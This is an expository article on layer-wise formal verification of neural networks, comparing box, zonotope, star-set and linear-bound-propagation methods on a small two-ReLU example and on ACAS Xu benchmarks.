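# Layer-wise verification of neural networks by propagating input regions

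## The problem: proving a property for every input in a region

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network does on every input in a given set. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. A typical claim is that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, or that a network advising an aircraft never reports a clear path when another aircraft is approaching head-on. Such a set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a proof cannot check them one at a time. Many methods instead treat the set as a geometric region and follow it through the network layer by layer.

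### What a feed-forward network computes

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, passes it through a fixed sequence of layers and returns another list of numbers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a constant vector b and an activation function σ, which together map a vector x to σ(Ax + b). The affine step Ax + b computes each neuron's pre-activation, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. The nonlinear function σ turns this into the neuron's post-activation, which goes on to the next layer. The most common nonlinear function in verified networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

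The layer map fₖ takes the values in layer k−1 to those in layer k. A network with n layers is the composition f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, with f₁ applied first.

A very small network will serve as the test case for every method that follows:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network's first layer map computes the two pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU to each. The second adds the results to give the output y. The hidden layer and the input region, the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], are the same as the first hidden layer and the input region in a worked example from *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 everywhere on that box.

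### Why testing points is not enough

One could simply try some inputs. The point (1, 0) gives 2, the point (0, 1) gives 1, and (−1, 0) gives 0. A million further points would all stay below 2.5 as well. This is evidence of a kind, but between the tested points there are always untested ones, and a ReLU network can do something quite different there. Take a network with one input x and add to its output the term

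(c/δ) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)].

This term takes three neurons and is zero except between a and a + 2δ, where it rises to a spike of height c. Given any finite set of test points, one can choose a and δ so that the spike falls between them and adding it changes no test result.

This difficulty arises in practice during certification. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose earlier certification included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They judged such testing insufficient to show that a continuous function has no faulty outputs. Testing can still disprove that claim, since one bad input is enough. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the deliberate search for such inputs falsification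 and class it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification.

### The formal statement

Let X be a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem, in the form that Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give it, is to decide whether

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Robustness around an image has this form. Let x₀ be an image that the network classifies correctly, and let X contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The network outputs one score per class, and Y is the set of score vectors in which the correct class scores strictly highest. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, build the property into the network by subtracting the best rival score from the correct one, so that the output is a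 single number. Proving robustness then means proving that this number, the worst-case margin, is positive throughout X.

A control rule takes much the same form. Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers (distance, two angles, two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is the recommended action. One rule that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder directly ahead and closing. X contains the states with a distance between 1500 and 1800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own, an own speed of at least 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of at least 960. Y contains the score vectors in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Their tool proved the rule for all 42 networks to which the rule applied.

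Verifiers often look for a counterexample, an x in X with f(x) outside Y, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

For the running network one can settle the matter by hand. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are four cases.

| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Part of the box | Output |
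|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2x₁ |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | −x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\| | 0 |

Each coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value, so no row gives an output above 2, and the sign conditions rule out outputs below 0. Every value t from 0 to 2 occurs, because the input (t/2, 0) gives t. The exact range is therefore [0, 2], and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5.

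### Images, preimages and approximations

The image of a region under a map is the set of all values that the map produces from points in the region. For the running network, the image of the box is the interval [0, 2]. The preimage of a set is the set of all points that the map sends into it, and it exists even when the map has no inverse function. For example, the running network has no inverse because it sends every point in the triangle x₁ ≤ −|x₂| to 0, but the preimage of {0} within the box still exists and is that triangle.

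The claim to verify is that the image of X lies inside Y or, equivalently, that X lies inside the preimage of Y. Kwiatkowska and Zhang accordingly sort methods into forward analysis, which starts from the inputs, and backward analysis, which starts from the outputs.

Exact images and preimages of real networks are usually too complicated to write down, so verifiers replace them with simpler sets. An outer approximation contains the true set, and an inner approximation lies within it. A forward proof needs an outer approximation of the image of X and succeeds if that approximation fits inside Y. An inner approximation of the image can only refute the property, by containing a point outside Y. A backward proof needs an inner approximation of the preimage of Y and succeeds if that approximation contains all of X.

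A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it decides every property, true or false, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound. Some are also complete, but many give up completeness for speed.

### Why following regions forward gives a proof

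Suppose a verifier starts with R₀ = X and chooses one region per layer, R₁ up to Rₙ, so that each contains the image of the one before:

fₖ(Rₖ₋₁) ⊆ Rₖ for k = 1, …, n.

This is the covering condition. It guarantees that the last region contains every output that the network can produce from X.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Take any x in X, and let zₖ be the vector of values it produces in layer k, with z₀ = x. Then z₀ lies in R₀ because R₀ = X. Suppose zₖ₋₁ lies in Rₖ₋₁. Then zₖ = fₖ(zₖ₋₁) lies in fₖ(Rₖ₋₁), which is contained in Rₖ by the covering condition. So zₖ lies in Rₖ for every k, and the output f(x) = zₙ lies in Rₙ. Since x was arbitrary, f(X) ⊆ Rₙ.

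The argument holds for regions of any shape, however the verifier found them. They may be boxes in one layer and more complex shapes in the next. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states the same principle in terms of functions on sets. If two operations each have a sound rule for propagating intervals, applying the rules in turn is sound for the composition. Its example multiplies a number by 3 and then applies ReLU. Multiplication turns the interval [2, 3] into [6, 9], and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

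The covering condition is slightly stronger than the conclusion requires. Each Rₖ only needs to contain the values that inputs in X produce in layer k, but checking this directly would mean knowing those values, which is the original problem. The covering condition involves only one layer map and two regions, so a verifier can check it locally. If Rₖ misses even one point of the image, though, it may miss a value that some input in X produces, and the later regions are then no longer guaranteed to contain that input's values.

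If Rₙ fits inside Y, every true output lies in Y and the property holds. If Rₙ does not fit, the property may still hold, because the only points of Rₙ outside Y may be ones that no input produces. Suppose a method encloses the outputs of the example network in [0, 2.4], which proves y ≤ 2.5. A cruder method that returns [0, 3] cannot prove this property, although it is true. It also cannot prove y ≤ 1.5, which is false, so a failed proof does not show whether a property is true or false. The verifier can then look for tighter regions, divide X into parts, or search for an actual counterexample.

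### The cost of exact answers

Without nonlinear functions, a network would be a single affine map, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the standard questions about it reduce to linear programs, which computers solve in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, however, Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that finding an input that meets given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions one can check quickly. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time in the worst case.

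The proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. To show that solutions are quick to check, Katz and colleagues had used the satisfying input as the certificate, but they did not show that it can be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU equation becomes linear, and a linear program can check whether a satisfying input with that pattern exists. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. They also showed that the problem is still hard for networks with one layer and a single output.

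A construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the hardness easy to see. Take a graph, give each vertex v an input xᵥ between 0 and 1, and for each edge between u and v add

ReLU(xᵤ − xᵥ) + ReLU(xᵥ − xᵤ) = |xᵤ − xᵥ|

to the output. The sum is convex in each input separately, so moving an input to 0 or to 1, whichever is better, never lowers the best achievable value. The maximum therefore occurs where every vertex has the value 0 or 1, and there the output counts the edges that join a 0 to a 1. For a triangle it is 2. Bounding this one-hidden-layer network exactly amounts to solving MAX-CUT, the classic NP-hard problem of dividing a graph in two so as to cut as many edges as possible.

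Soltanalian proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network, even after Gaussian noise of a fixed size is added to each coefficient. The theorem concerns the worst choice of starting network, so it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Verification also gets harder as the number of inputs and layers grows. Plain enumeration takes time exponential in the product of input dimension and depth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is essentially optimal for some of these problems under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability.

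Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Deciding whether the property holds for every input is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out, but a fast algorithm for either problem would also solve the other. Counting or fully describing the inputs that produce a given output is harder still.

### One formula or one layer at a time

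The direct route to an exact answer is to write the whole network as one logical formula and hand it to a solver. Bollig shows that this translation takes only polynomial time. For the running example, the formula asks for numbers that satisfy

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂
- either p ≤ 0 and u = 0, or p > 0 and u = p
- either q ≤ 0 and v = 0, or q > 0 and v = q
- y = u + v and y > 2.5.

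The property holds exactly when no such numbers exist. The formula is short, but each "either … or" doubles the number of cases. Two neurons give the four cases in the table above, while the 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰, more than 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues ran general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about these networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the best solved three. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Like the others, Reluplex works on the whole network at once, but it splits a ReLU into cases only when other repairs fail, and it often had to split only about a tenth of them. The exponential worst case is therefore a poor guide to how long any particular network takes to verify, though Reluplex still ran out of time on some harder properties.

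Working layer by layer was attractive because each step involves only one weight matrix and one simple nonlinear function, and the verifier carries forward a region instead of a growing tree of cases. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) gave scalability as their reason for propagating a search through the hidden layers in this way. Dividing the network into layers does not by itself remove the hardness, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. If every region had to equal the exact image, its description could grow as fast as the list of cases. The covering condition reduces the work by letting the verifier replace a complicated image with a larger but simpler region, though the verifier then returns "unknown" for some true properties.

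## Pushing a region forward: boxes, zonotopes and star sets

A verifier meets the covering condition by building its regions from a family of shapes that it can store and transform with little memory and computation. Each family needs one rule for the affine step Ax + b and another for the nonlinear function.

The running network is small enough that we can draw the regions the shapes have to cover. Its two pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its post-activations are a₁ and a₂. The affine step maps the input box to the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. ReLU then maps the diamond onto the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). On that triangle, y = a₁ + a₂ ranges over [0, 2].

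### Boxes

A box stores an interval [l, u] for each neuron and nothing else. A neuron's pre-activation is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. Let A⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The new bounds are

l′ = A⁺l + A⁻u + b and u′ = A⁺u + A⁻l + b.

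Positive and negative weights must be handled separately when computing bounds. For z₂ = x₁ − x₂, setting both inputs to their upper bounds gives 1 − 1 = 0, but the input (1, −1) gives 2, so a verifier that used 0 as the upper bound would be unsound.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) shows that one can equally well track the midpoint m and radius r of each interval. The rule becomes m′ = Am + b and r′ = |A|r, where |A| contains the absolute values of the weights. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) prefer this form in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* because it takes two matrix products instead of four. ReLU never decreases, so it maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Propagating the intervals through the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

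In the running example, both pre-activations get the interval [−2, 2], both post-activations get [0, 2], and the output gets [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 does not prove y ≤ 2.5.

Each neuron's interval is exact on its own, so the error comes from combining the intervals. Only the input (1, 1) gives a₁ = 2, and only (1, −1) gives a₂ = 2, so no input gives both. Because the two neurons depend on the same inputs, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ can never exceed 2, but a box cannot represent this constraint. It therefore includes the unreachable corner (2, 2), and half the area of the pre-activation box lies outside the diamond.

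A similar loss at the output is easy to avoid. Suppose the last layer computes two class scores, a + 1 and a, from a single neuron a in [0, 2]. The first score is always higher by 1, but the scores' separate intervals, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap. Gowal and colleagues merge the comparison with the last affine map and bound the difference directly, which gives exactly 1 in this example.

*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) notes that interval bounds can be extremely loose for ordinary deep networks. How loose they are also depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues included the interval bounds in the training loss to favour weights that make the bounds tight, then measured robustness with an exact solver. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification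 fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the connection between neurons by writing all of them as formulas in the same variables. It consists of a centre c and a matrix G, whose columns are the generators:

Z = {c + Ge : every eᵢ lies in [−1, 1]}.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a hypercube. The variables e range over a cube in many dimensions, and the formula projects that cube into the space of neurons. An affine layer changes only the projection, replacing c with Ac + b and G with AG, and this step is exact. Bounds on a neuron also take little computation, because they are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.

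In the running example, x₁ and x₂ already range over [−1, 1], so they can serve as the first two variables. The formulas z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ then describe the diamond exactly.

ReLU is harder. If l ≥ 0, the neuron keeps its formula, and if u ≤ 0, its value becomes 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that its pre-activation can be negative or positive within the region. The image of the diamond under ReLU is a triangle, which no zonotope can equal because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The verifier therefore has to use a relaxation, which replaces ReLU with simpler constraints that every point on its graph satisfies.

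To derive the usual one, draw the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), whose slope is λ = u/(u − l). The difference ReLU(z) − λz is 0 at z = 0 and grows to −ul/(u − l) at both ends of the interval. The graph therefore lies in a parallelogram of slope λ and that vertical height. With μ equal to half the height, a new variable e covers the gap:

a = λz + μ + μe, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same formula as code for DeepZ, a well-known zonotope method. For l = −2 and u = 2 it becomes aᵢ = zᵢ/2 + 1/2 + eᵢ/2. Adding the two neurons gives

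y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2,

and so y lies in [−1, 3]. The x₂ terms cancel, which is the information that the box had lost. What remains is relaxation error. At the input (1, 0) both neurons output 1, but the parallelograms allow 1.5 each, which gives y = 3. At (−1, 0) the parallelograms allow −0.5 each, although ReLU never returns a negative number.

The zonotope has a better upper bound than the box but a worse lower one. Choosing slope 0 instead gives the rule a = 1 + e, which reproduces the interval [0, 2] and leads back to the box's bounds, [0, 4]. Neither slope's parallelogram contains the other, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* points out that richer shapes generally allow more of these incomparable rules. A verifier can run both rules and intersect the results, since both contain the true outputs, but here the intersection is [0, 3], which is still not enough.

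A sound relaxation can also be larger than necessary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same network on the smaller box [0, 1] × [0, 1]. There z₁ lies in [0, 2] and is stable, so only z₂, in [−1, 1], needs a new generator. The paper uses 0.5 for both the offset and the new coefficient, which gives an output range of [0, 3]. The formula above gives 0.25 for each and shrinks the range to [0, 2.5]. Both ranges are sound, but only the second proves the property on this quarter of the original box.

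Shared variables help even more when comparing two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. Athavale and colleagues propagate a separate zonotope for the difference between the runs, written in the same variables so that common terms cancel. They used this method to analyse a form of robustness over the whole input space, for networks with 500 ReLUs and networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs each. Earlier verifiers of that property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs.

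Each unstable neuron adds one more generator, so large analyses sometimes merge generators to save memory. The original variables stay in the formulas throughout, and a verifier can later use their coefficients to narrow the input region.

### Approximate star sets and the triangle

The parallelogram contains negative values of ReLU because a zonotope's variables range over an entire cube. A star set removes this restriction by adding linear constraints on the variables:

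S = {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

This set is the image of a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, under a linear map, shifted by c. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built a verifier on this representation in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. An affine layer changes c to Ac + b and V to AV, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Cutting the set with a half-space hᵀx ≤ g adds the single constraint (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc. Both operations are exact. A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints describe a cube, and every bounded convex polytope is a star.

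In the approximate version, each unstable neuron receives a new variable a with three constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. Its area is −ul/2, half that of the zonotope's parallelogram. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) observe in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* that the triangle is the tightest convex choice for one neuron.

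For the running network, the upper edges are a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, and the constraints aᵢ ≥ 0 give y ≥ 0, so the range is [0, 3]. The lower bound is now exact, but the upper bound is unchanged because the triangle and the parallelogram share their upper edge. The point with input (1, 0) and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 satisfies every constraint, although the network produces a₁ = a₂ = 1 for that input.

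So relaxing each neuron as tightly as possible does not give the tightest relaxation of the layer. The convex hull of all true combinations (x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂) would give y ≤ 2, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. But exact convex hulls can need very large descriptions. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) gives the example of the set of inputs for which the output of a two-input, one-output network exceeds a threshold. The exact convex hull of that set took 2,047 generators and 1,792 constraints, although the set lies in a plane.

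Star sets also lose the cheap bounds of zonotopes. To find l and u for a neuron, the verifier has to minimise and maximise a linear function over the constraints, which means solving linear programs. If all N neurons in a network are unstable, the final star has N extra variables and 3N extra constraints, so the programs grow from layer to layer. (Some methods avoid them by keeping only a few linear bounds per neuron and substituting these back to the input.)

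For images, the number of linear programs becomes a problem. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) uses stars whose centre and generators are whole images. A convolution is an affine map, so the tool applies it with the bias to the centre and without the bias to each generator. Finding the exact range of every value in a 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per program. The tool therefore first makes a quick estimate from the ranges of the variables, and solves linear programs only where that estimate is inconclusive.

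### Exact star sets and the number of pieces

At an unstable neuron, the exact version cuts the star along z = 0 instead of using a relaxation. The part with z ≥ 0 stays as it is, and in the other part the neuron's row of c and V becomes zero. Each part is again a star, and the network so far is affine on each.

In the running network, two cuts produce four stars. One covers the whole triangle of post-activations, two cover its edges on the axes, and the fourth is the point (0, 0). Together their outputs span [0, 2], the exact range, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

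The variables α still identify inputs, so an exact analysis that finds a violation can also return every input that causes it. On one ACAS Xu network, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars, 60 of which reached outputs forbidden by a deliberately chosen property. Building the complete set of counterexamples from these 60 stars took less than a second.

In the worst case each unstable neuron doubles the number of stars, which gives 2ᴺ for N neurons. A simple example shows how depth produces this. On [0, 1], the function

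T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Only its second neuron is unstable. Cutting there gives two stars, and T stretches each of them over the whole of [0, 1]. If the next layer applies T again, the verifier has to cut both, and after 20 layers it holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 stars. Their union is still just the interval [0, 1]. The pieces are numerous because each depends on the input in a different way.

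In practice, the number of stars is usually much smaller than 2ᴺ, since most combinations of signs are impossible. For example, with two inputs and one layer of 50 neurons, the cuts are 50 lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 1,276 parts. The 421 stars above came from a network with 300 ReLUs.

### Precision against time on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property the network satisfies. They implemented the zonotope method in their own tool.

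| Shape | Range of y in the running example | ACAS Xu cases proved | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 4] | not tested | not tested |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | 5 of 17 | 0.05–0.10 s |
| Approximate star | [0, 3] | 14 of 17 | 5.5–13.8 s |
| Exact star | [0, 2] | 17 of 17 | 6.3–1,481 s |

The exact method ran on 90 processor cores and the others on one, so the gap in total computation is larger than the gap in running time. On these networks the triangle was clearly worth the extra computation, since it settled nine cases that the zonotope left undecided and never took more than 14 seconds. The longest exact run took almost 25 minutes, for a property that the zonotope proved in 0.07 seconds. It therefore makes sense to try the faster shapes first.

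### How errors grow with depth

For boxes, errors can grow even without a nonlinear function. Applying the affine step of the running network twice turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and then (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range of each coordinate is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first step and [−4, 4] after the second, which is twice as wide as the true range. Each further pair of steps doubles this ratio, so after 20 steps the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges. Zonotopes and stars are exact here because they keep track of how each coordinate depends on x₁ and x₂.

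Their errors start with relaxation, and a later layer can amplify them. Suppose the running network had one more neuron, w = ReLU(y − 2.5). The true output y never exceeds 2, so this neuron is off (w = 0) for every input in the box. But the zonotope's bounds on y are [−1, 3], so its bounds on the new pre-activation are [−3.5, 0.5]. The neuron therefore appears unstable and gets its own relaxation, which encloses w in [−0.44, 0.5]. The approximate star gives [0, 0.5] and the box gives [0, 1.5]. Only the exact star shows that the neuron is always off.

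This effect compounds from layer to layer. For a pre-activation in [−r, r], the parallelogram has height r/2, so wider bounds increase the relaxation error. That error passes through the next weight matrix, widens the next bounds and can make more neurons look unstable. Tran and colleagues warn that a method that is imprecise on small networks may produce very large errors on deep ones.

Their robustness measurements on MNIST are consistent with this, but cover only five networks. With a single hidden layer, zonotopes and approximate stars proved robustness up to the same size of disturbance. With five hidden layers and 250 neurons, zonotopes proved robustness up to a disturbance of 0.0087 and approximate stars up to 0.0101. The advantage of stars did not depend on depth alone, since it was larger on a network with two wide layers than on either network with five layers.

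### Hybrid zonotopes

An exact analysis can represent all its pieces together as one hybrid zonotope. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) defines this as a set with ordinary generators, whose variables lie in [−1, 1], and binary generators, whose variables are either −1 or 1. Linear equations constrain the variables. Each choice of values for the binary variables gives one convex piece, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these pieces.

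One binary variable can encode which side of zero a neuron's input is on, so the image of a hybrid zonotope under a ReLU network is exactly another hybrid zonotope. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses this result in training. For the network in the running example, a single hybrid zonotope with two binary variables represents all four stars.

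The description now grows steadily with the number of unstable neurons instead of doubling with each one. But to decide whether the set contains a point with y > 2.5, a solver has to search through the binary choices, and in the worst case it must try exponentially many.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of binary variables. Their method ranks the unstable neurons of all layers by the area of their triangles and relaxes those with the smallest areas until it meets the limit, because dropping their binary variables adds few impossible points. The analysis is exact if the limit is high enough, and every unstable neuron is relaxed if the limit is zero. Merging neurons before the analysis is another way to control the size.

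### Smooth functions and polynomial zonotopes

Sigmoid and tanh have no linear segments, so splitting a region into finitely many pieces does not make them linear on each piece. Boxes handle them easily because both functions are increasing, so their values at the ends of the input interval are the ends of the output interval.

To propagate a zonotope through a curved function, the verifier needs a line and a guaranteed bound on the distance between that line and the curve. For a function g and a slope λ, it must enclose g(z) − λz for every z in [l, u]. Checking only the two ends can miss the extremes. For example, the chord of the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on [−2, 2] has a slope of about 0.19. With this slope as λ, σ(z) − λz is 0.5 at both ends, so checking only those points would wrongly suggest that the curve is a straight line. The extremes of σ(z) − λz are in the interior, where the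 slope of the curve equals λ.

*PaRoT* (2020) finds these points in closed form. With Y = e⁻ᶻ the condition becomes

λ + (2λ − 1)Y + λY² = 0,

and the two solutions give z ≈ ±1.07. There the difference is about 0.46 and 0.54. After rounding outwards, the rule for this neuron is a = 0.19z + 0.5 + 0.042e. ReLU on the same interval needed a new coefficient of 0.5, so on an interval of this width the smooth function is much easier to enclose.

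Some recurrent networks multiply a sigmoid by a tanh, as *RNN-Guard* (2023) notes, so the verifier must bound the error of a function of two variables.

A line approximates a curve poorly over a wide interval. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the variables as well as linear terms, so they can represent curved sets. For example, the points (α, α²) with α in [−1, 1] form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent exactly. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026), a study of neural networks built from analog circuits, uses polynomial zonotopes because their enclosures are tight and quick to compute.

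The image of a polynomial zonotope under a polynomial function can be computed exactly, but *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that no polynomial zonotope can equal the graph of a sigmoid. A verifier therefore needs a polynomial that approximates the sigmoid and a bound on the error over the whole interval.

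The choice of polynomial can greatly affect the width of the enclosure. A Taylor polynomial matches the function at one point and can be very inaccurate further away. For the sigmoid around 0, the Taylor series converges only up to a distance of π, so a higher degree does not help on a wider interval. A Chebyshev polynomial is fitted to the whole interval and has no such limit. Xie and Alanwar compared the two on 1/(1 + 25x²) over [−1, 1] with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was 3 × 10⁷ times wider than the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times wider. The difference was smaller on a trained classifier with a spiral-shaped boundary, where changing only the polynomial let them certify a further five to seven percentage points of the input plane.

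## Linear bounds substituted back to the input, and case splitting

Zonotopes are quick to compute but often too loose, while star sets are tighter but need linear programs to bound each neuron. Linear bound propagation avoids those programs. It bounds each neuron's nonlinear function between two straight lines, then uses these lines to bound the network's output between two linear functions of the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version of this method. On one processor core, CROWN certified a robustness bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

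### Two lines per neuron

A stable neuron is already linear, so both lines equal its exact formula. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z in [l, u], the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that approximate star sets use. The lower line is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. CROWN uses this one line in place of the triangle's two lower edges. This loses some precision, but with only one line on each side, the verifier can eliminate a neuron by substitution, without a solver.

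### From the output back to the input

To bound the output from above, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's post-activations. It then repeats two steps until only inputs remain:

1. Replace each post-activation with one of its lines. A positive coefficient calls for the upper line and a negative coefficient for the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
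2. Replace each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the previous layer. This step is exact.

The result has the form f(x) ≤ gᵀx + h for every x in the region. On a box with midpoint m and half-widths rᵢ, the largest value of the right-hand side is gᵀm + h + Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ. A lower bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged.

In the running network, each upper line is z/2 + 1, as in the approximate star. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, work through the same two neurons:

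y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is the approximate star's upper bound, found without a linear program. The x₂ terms can cancel because the verifier substitutes numbers only at the end, whereas interval arithmetic substitutes them at the hidden layer.

The substitution bounds the forward image even though it runs backward through the formulas, because it produces bounds on f(x) that hold for every x in X. Computing a preimage would instead start from a set of outputs and find the inputs that map into it.

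The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs bounds on every hidden neuron. It gets them by treating each hidden neuron as an output and substituting back to the input. Since every layer needs its own backward pass, the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

The resulting intervals do not always satisfy the covering condition. In the running network, values from the hidden intervals [0, 2] and [0, 2] can sum to anything in [0, 4], but back-substitution gives an output interval with an upper end of 3. The bound is still sound, because each inequality in the chain holds for every x in X, and the interval therefore contains every output the network can produce from X.

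### Tuning the lower slopes

Any α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice affects the bound. For the running network, the lower lines give

y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂),

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on the box is −2 max(α₁, α₂). With both slopes at 1 the lower bound is −2. With both at 1/2, which makes the lower lines parallel to the upper ones, it is −1, the same as the zonotope's. With both at 0 it is 0, which is exact.

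Many verifiers choose the lines that enclose the smallest area. On [−2, 2] every slope encloses the same area, so this rule does not distinguish the best slope from the worst. Even so, choosing slopes neuron by neuron let Zhang and colleagues certify disturbances up to 26% larger than those certified by an earlier method that always used parallel lines.

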